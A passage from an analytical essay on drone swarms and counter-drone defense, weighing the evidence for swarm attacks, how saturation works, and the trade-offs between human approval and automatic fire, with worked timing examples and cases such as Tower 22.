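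The evidence for an Iranian swarm is much weaker. Iran shot down an American F-15E on April 3, 2026. Cohen and Lillis reported for CNN in *Downed US pilot reported seeing Iranian drones swarm in ‘jellyfish’ formation* that the pilot described several drones moving as one, with smaller drones hanging below the larger ones like legs. The pilot had a concussion, and intelligence officials disagreed about how to interpret the account. TWZ's *What Was The “Jellyfish-Like” Drone Swarm The Downed F-15E Pilot Reportedly Saw* suggests other possibilities, including balloons, birds, a screen of drones placed in the jet's path, and secret American or Israeli drones.

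In August, an unnamed senior US officer told The New York Times that Iranian drones had passed the jet's position, speed and direction to commanders before a shoulder-fired missile hit it. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Did Sensors On Iranian Drones Help Shoot Down F-15E?*, point out that a single drone with a camera could have provided such rough information, and that the drones that tracked the jet may have been unrelated to the "jellyfish". The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report August 12 2026* (2026) refers to a swarm and finds the CNN and Times reports consistent, but it relies on those same reports, so it adds no independent evidence. A drone that reports to a commander is doing reconnaissance, and nobody has shown that these drones shared information with one another.

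### Jamming and gunfire

Very few swarms have come under attack, so doubts about how they would cope rest mostly on expert judgment. Samuel Bendett of the research organization CNA told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the chips, battlefield data and experience exist, but nobody has put them together. In 2022, Chinese researchers had drones find their own way through a bamboo forest, but the obstacles were stationary and nothing shot at the drones. Bendett expects a swarm to manage better against a fixed target like an airfield than against a moving force. Mike Studeman, a retired rear admiral who led the Office of Naval Intelligence, listed jamming, lasers and microwave weapons among the surprises that a swarm's software might not cover. He considered true swarms "probably a bridge too far today" for complex operations, though he thought they were coming soon.

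Swarmer's experience gives some support to both sides. At one stage the drones exchanged so much data that they overloaded their own network. According to DeepLearning.AI, they also can't take evasive action when someone fires at them. But the operator can transmit to them only once a minute, which leaves an enemy little to interfere with, and the drones' links to one another are short, which makes them harder to disrupt.

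Coordination replaces a long radio link to a pilot with several short ones between drones. The drones at Zaporizhzhia apparently had neither kind of link. For an attacker worried mainly about jamming, it may be simpler to give each drone its own target recognition and leave out communication. If so, electronic warfare will lead armies to adopt autonomous drones faster than swarms, and Kallenborn's warning about machines that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers will apply to attacks that don't involve swarms.

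### Saturation without a swarm

Even if these doubts are justified, defenders still face large numbers of drones. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that Iran had fired between 8,000 and 9,000 drones and missiles. In the first week of March, Iran relied mainly on long-range one-way attack drones, including several Shahed models, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) objects to the routine description of Russia's large Shahed attacks as swarms. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, avoided the word when he told NATO officers in 2025 that he knew of no member country able to defend its cities against 200 to 300 Shaheds a day.

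However, whether a defense is saturated depends on how many drones it has to deal with at once, not on the total. If sixty drones arrive evenly over an hour, the defense has a minute for each. If they all arrive within a minute, it has one second for each, and an attacker can arrange this just by timing their arrival. The defense may run out of ammunition even before it runs out of time. Tollast writes that an attack by dozens of drones would soon empty Arena, a Russian system that shoots down projectiles aimed at armored vehicles, even if it could find a new target quickly after every shot.

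True swarming would also let an attacker do more damage with the drones that survive. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that one drone could take over from another that was lost. A swarm that discovered air defenses might also send some of its drones to draw fire and open a gap for the rest.

Suppose 20 drones attack ten targets, two to each, and the defense shoots down ten drones at random. If the drones' assignments are fixed, an average of 7.6 targets still get hit, because some targets lose both attackers while others keep both. A swarm that reassigned its survivors perfectly could hit all ten. But 30 preprogrammed drones, three to a target, would hit 9.7 on average if the defense could still stop only ten. In this example, ten extra drones are worth nearly as much as perfect coordination, so an attacker with cheap drones and unreliable software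 would do better to buy more drones.

The example slightly overstates the advantage of numbers because it assumes that extra drones cause no trouble for their owner. Tollast mentions evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, which lack good planning software, are less efficient than smaller ones. Better planning could fix some of this inefficiency without making the salvo a swarm. One operator with a mission-planning application can already direct tens of large drones.

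A true swarm's ability to change shape might be its most troublesome feature for a defense that keeps a human in the loop. One order can cover a whole formation only while it is clear which drones belong to it. That is fairly easy to tell when the drones fly fixed courses. But if a swarm splits up, sends a few drones ahead as bait and regroups on the other side of the base, the operator may have to decide again which drones the order covers.

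## The Army's case that mass attacks outpace human decisions

In early 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of capabilities and requirements at the JCO, expected attacks by "hundreds or potentially thousands" of drones and wanted defenses to respond as fast as possible. But he said the military did not yet have the authority to take the human "out of the loop", according to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*. He understood policy to require a person to authorize the engagement at some point.

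Pelini didn't ask for authority to let weapons fire without human approval. He said a fast system might offer firing solutions to an operator, which keeps a person in the loop, or might "operate within a set of parameters", which may not. The policy he described was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which already allowed supervised weapons at staffed sites to fire by themselves. Rules of engagement can be tighter than the directive, which may explain the difference.

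Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who directed the JCO at the time, went further in August 2025 as head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command. He wanted a defense that could reliably identify a threat and then "auto-select the right interceptor or non-kinetic capability". "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. Defense One reported this as a call for defenses that can take out drones without involving a human, but that wording is the reporter's. A system can select the interceptor automatically and still require a person to approve the shot.

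According to the same article, Gainey thought having more sensors, intelligence and people was more important than relying on autonomy alone. He had given a reason to invest in people two years earlier, in CSIS's *Countering Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2023). Marine air defenders at one site and troops without their training at a nearby site used the same equipment, and their success rates differed by 30 percent. Two sites are a small sample, and one may have faced harder attacks. Still, if training makes that much difference, the speed of a human crew isn't fixed.

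JIATF 401, which replaced the JCO, is more cautious in the handbook it released in July 2026. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*, the task force describes AI as a tool that sorts sensor data and flags anomalies while people decide what to engage. The task force expects to allow more autonomy in combat than at home, depending on the rules of engagement, the risk to civilians and who is legally accountable. It also wants commanders to delegate authority and rehearse what to do when identification is incomplete, so that a junior officer doesn't have to call someone during an attack.

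The handbook isn't binding. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who directs the task force, calls it "not a technical manual or detailed set of rules" in Military Times' *Inside the Pentagon’s new handbook on countering drones* (2026). But his own remarks agree with it. In an interview with CTC Sentinel (2026), he said he wants sensors well outside a base's perimeter to "increase our decision space", and called authorities and approvals a greater challenge than technology. He mostly means permission to own, connect and use equipment, though his list includes the authority to engage a target. The task force has also tested Bumblebee, an interceptor drone that uses automatic target recognition in its final attack, so he isn't against automation.

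### Fifty drones in 100 seconds

None of these officers says how many drones get through because a person has to approve each shot. The following example uses hypothetical numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

If fifty drones fly toward a base together at 30 meters per second and radar detects them 3 kilometers away, the defenders have 100 seconds. One person who approves a target every 5 seconds can approve 20 of them. One gun that needs 4 seconds per target can engage 25. Removing approval raises the total only from 20 to 25, and the other 25 drones still get through. If the person instead approves groups of ten, at 10 seconds per group, the gun can also engage 25 without removing human approval.

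The results change with the number of guns, their range and the speed of the drones:

| Defense | Approval one by one | Approval in groups of ten | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gun | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Two guns | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Two guns, drones twice as fast | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| One gun that reaches only 1 km | 8 | 8 | 8 |

These figures ignore start-up delays and misses, and assume that the person keeps approving targets while the guns fire. Except in the last row, they also assume that a gun can hit drones as soon as radar detects them.

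With two guns, one-by-one approval is the main limit on the defense, which stops 30 fewer drones as a result. Pelini and Gainey are right to worry about this, especially as bases acquire more weapons. But group approval lets the defense stop all 30. With a short-range gun, approval doesn't reduce the number of drones stopped, because the person can approve firing on 13 drones before the first one comes within range, and the gun has time to engage only eight.

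Earlier detection also helps. If radar picked up the drones at 7.5 kilometers, one person would have time to approve firing on each of the 50 individually. This is the practical value of Ross's "decision space", although a longer warning doesn't extend the gun's range.

Five seconds per approval may be optimistic. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes an Army brigade that had to defend bases in the Middle East with radar software from the 1990s. Soldiers sometimes had to go through 14 menus and clicks to fire an interceptor. If a crew needed 30 seconds per drone, it would approve only three in the example, and automatic fire would raise the total to 25. The Army could get most of that gain by replacing the bad software while keeping human approval.

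### The test at Yuma

In June 2024, the JCO tested defenses against mass attacks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Eight companies brought nine systems, which variously used machine guns, guided rockets, jammers and interceptor drones. The companies didn't know the details of the scenario beforehand. The attackers ranged from drones under 20 pounds to jets and propeller aircraft over 1,000 pounds, according to Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* (2024). The test manager said in The Aviationist's *U.S. Army Tests Counter-UAS Systems To Tackle Drone Swarm Threats* (2024) that earlier demonstrations he knew of had sent drones in waves or one after another. At Yuma, the attackers came from nearly every direction at almost the same time.

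The testers aimed to launch 50 drones in each session, but the conditions and unreliable targets held the average to just over 40. They compared the systems by counting how many drones got within 500 meters, according to the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable on JCO Industry Day Demo #5* (2024), but officials did not release the counts. Colonel Michael Parent, the JCO's acquisitions chief, said that some systems had been very effective against some types of drones but that not every company got the results it wanted. He declined to say whether any system had stopped more than half the drones.

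Parent's main conclusion was that no single sensor or weapon could beat such an attack. The test also strained the software that assigns weapons to targets. Parent notes that a defense must avoid engaging the same drone several times and must deal with the most urgent threats first (Lacdan, 2024, *Joint Counter-Small UAS Office conducts successful counter drone-swarm demonstration*). Several companies advertised AI for this purpose. A computer can track which of 50 drones have been engaged and which are most urgent far better than a person can, but an operator could still approve its choices.

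The JCO recorded how operators worked with the equipment but announced no findings on their workload, so the public results don't show how long decisions took, whether operators fell behind, or whether a system with less human involvement did better. Even good test scores would need to be confirmed in combat. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that prototypes sent to the brigade in the Middle East had easily beaten imitation enemy drones in the United States, then all failed against real Iranian-made ones.

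### Whether speed requires automatic fire

That brigade provides the best combat evidence about human crews. Between October 2023 and February 2024, it shot down 93 of roughly 115 drones aimed at the eight bases it protected. Most of the soldiers who shot them down weren't air defense specialists. They had 30 seconds to two minutes to detect, identify and fire on each drone, and they did all of it manually.

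However, the drones usually came alone or in pairs, and the largest attack was five Shahed-136s spaced 15 minutes apart. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that a manual, one-at-a-time process "will fail against larger attacks". The brigade never faced a larger attack, so this is a forecast, but the timing example suggests they are right.

They want the Army to put its sensors and weapons on a single interface and use AI to identify drones faster and match weapons to targets. They call these algorithms "decision support", so a person could still approve the result. They also think automation has limits, because a defense that shoots drones one by one will eventually run out of interceptors or fail to re-aim in time, however good its software.

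CNAS tested future attacks, including an autonomous swarm of about 220 small drones, in a tabletop exercise set 42 days into a war with China over Taiwan. The organizers scripted the Chinese side, so the exercise can't show how likely such an attack is or how well real equipment would work. But the teams that planned the American defense had trouble covering air bases about 100 miles apart, a problem faster decisions wouldn't fix, because most counter-drone weapons have a short range and each base needs its own.

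The shortage of interceptors is just as serious. The Army bought 172 Coyotes, its main counter-drone interceptors, in 2022 and 203 in 2023. The brigade had so few that it moved them among its bases almost daily. A new counter-drone battery would have 60 to 80 missiles, four on each of its 15 to 20 launchers, to help protect a division that may cover nearly 20 miles of front. A single attack by 50 drones would use up most of them even if every missile hit. An automatic system that fired at decoys would run out sooner.

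In a February 2026 article, Pettyjohn and Campbell similarly argued that swarms or large raids combining drones with missiles would quickly overwhelm current defenses, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *CNAS Insights* (2026). They recommended several layers of defense rather than any single technology. They agree with the Army about the danger, but they emphasize more and better equipment, with automation as one part of it.

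### Other ways to save time

The brigade saved time by requiring less evidence that a drone was hostile. At first, crews had to confirm what a drone was from its appearance or electronic signature, which often took too long. They switched to a rule that treated an object as hostile if it flew toward the base the way known enemy drones did, through airspace that American aircraft weren't supposed to use. A person still made the decision. The rule was imperfect, since militants had learned to send drones along the corridors that American aircraft used for landing.

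Group approval speeds up the decision as long as the drones stay together, but it also makes each mistake larger. If one of the defender's own drones is flying home near the attackers, an order that covers the whole formation may include that drone.

Supervised automatic fire removes the wait for approval, but a supervisor's veto becomes less useful as the defense gets faster. With one gun in the example, the supervisor has 4 seconds to notice a mistake before the gun moves on to the next target. With two guns, there is a new target every 2 seconds on average. A supervisor who needs 5 seconds to judge whether a target is hostile can't check each one. The supervisor can still shut everything down if something looks badly wrong, so this arrangement suits places where friendly aircraft are rare and easy to keep away.

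A high-power microwave weapon hits many drones at once, so a single human decision can cover much of an attack. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider it the technology most capable of defeating swarms. But it reaches only a few kilometers, and an air base would need several of them. If it fails, the drones will be too close for the defenders to try anything else. It can also damage friendly electronics, so switching it on is a more serious decision than shooting at one drone.

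Nets, bunkers and aircraft shelters work without anyone identifying a drone, can't shoot down a friendly aircraft, and keep working when the interceptors run out. Nets do little against bombs dropped from above, people need warning to reach a bunker, and a large attack may overwhelm a hangar. But these defenses reduce the harm from the 25 drones that get past the single gun in the example, which no change in the approval process can do.

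Attackers will adapt to any of these defenses. Kallenborn and Plichta (2024) point out in *Breaking the Shield* that jamming a drone's radio link can't stop it if it needs no outside commands. This makes the choice about automation harder, because jamming is one of the less dangerous defenses to automate. As drones become more autonomous, defenders will have to rely more on guns and interceptors, and mistakes with those are more likely to kill someone.

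### Mistakes and delays

Patriot air defense batteries mistakenly shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, even though human operators were present. In March, a battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, killing both crew members. Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software.

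Drones are slower than the missiles that Patriot crews were looking for, so a crew may have longer to check a target. But drones are easier to mistake for something else. The medium-sized drones in the JIATF 401 handbook fly at 70 to 140 miles per hour, as do many light aircraft and helicopters. The brigade's rule about hostile behavior depended on the military controlling the airspace. Near a civilian airport, an unexpected aircraft is much more likely to be flown by a lost private pilot than by an attacker.

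Even at sea, where Phalanx has operated for decades, identification can go wrong. US forces shot down one of their own F/A-18s during the last six months of the Red Sea campaign against Yemen's Houthis, which ended in May 2025. Over land, defenders must also consider the people below. Parent said at the U.S. Army briefing that interceptor drones are safer than most other weapons for defending the homeland, and that guns, jammers and directed energy are much harder to use there. According to CTC Sentinel's interview with Ross, the task force has had to work with the Federal Aviation Administration to get lasers approved for American airspace.

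Supporters of faster defenses can reply that waiting can also kill. On October 18, 2023, two drones attacked al-Tanf, an American garrison in Syria. The crew had to identify the first drone visually before firing, and it hit the base before they could. They then acted faster and destroyed the second. The attack caused only minor injuries, but the delay could have been fatal if the warhead had been heavier or the target more crowded.

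In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers and injured 40 people at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, investigators found that radar had detected the drone but the crew had dismissed the signal as too distant, too slow, or possibly birds or trash. A system that investigated every unknown object, or at least alerted the crew to it, might have saved those soldiers.

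It is less clear that automatic fire would have helped at Tower 22. The crew never decided whether to shoot because they failed to recognize a threat. An automatic gun would also have had to recognize it correctly, and older radars in the region showed dozens of false tracks. According to early reports, an American surveillance drone was landing at the base at the time. A gun set to fire at anything suspicious might have stopped the attacker, but it might also have shot down the American drone.
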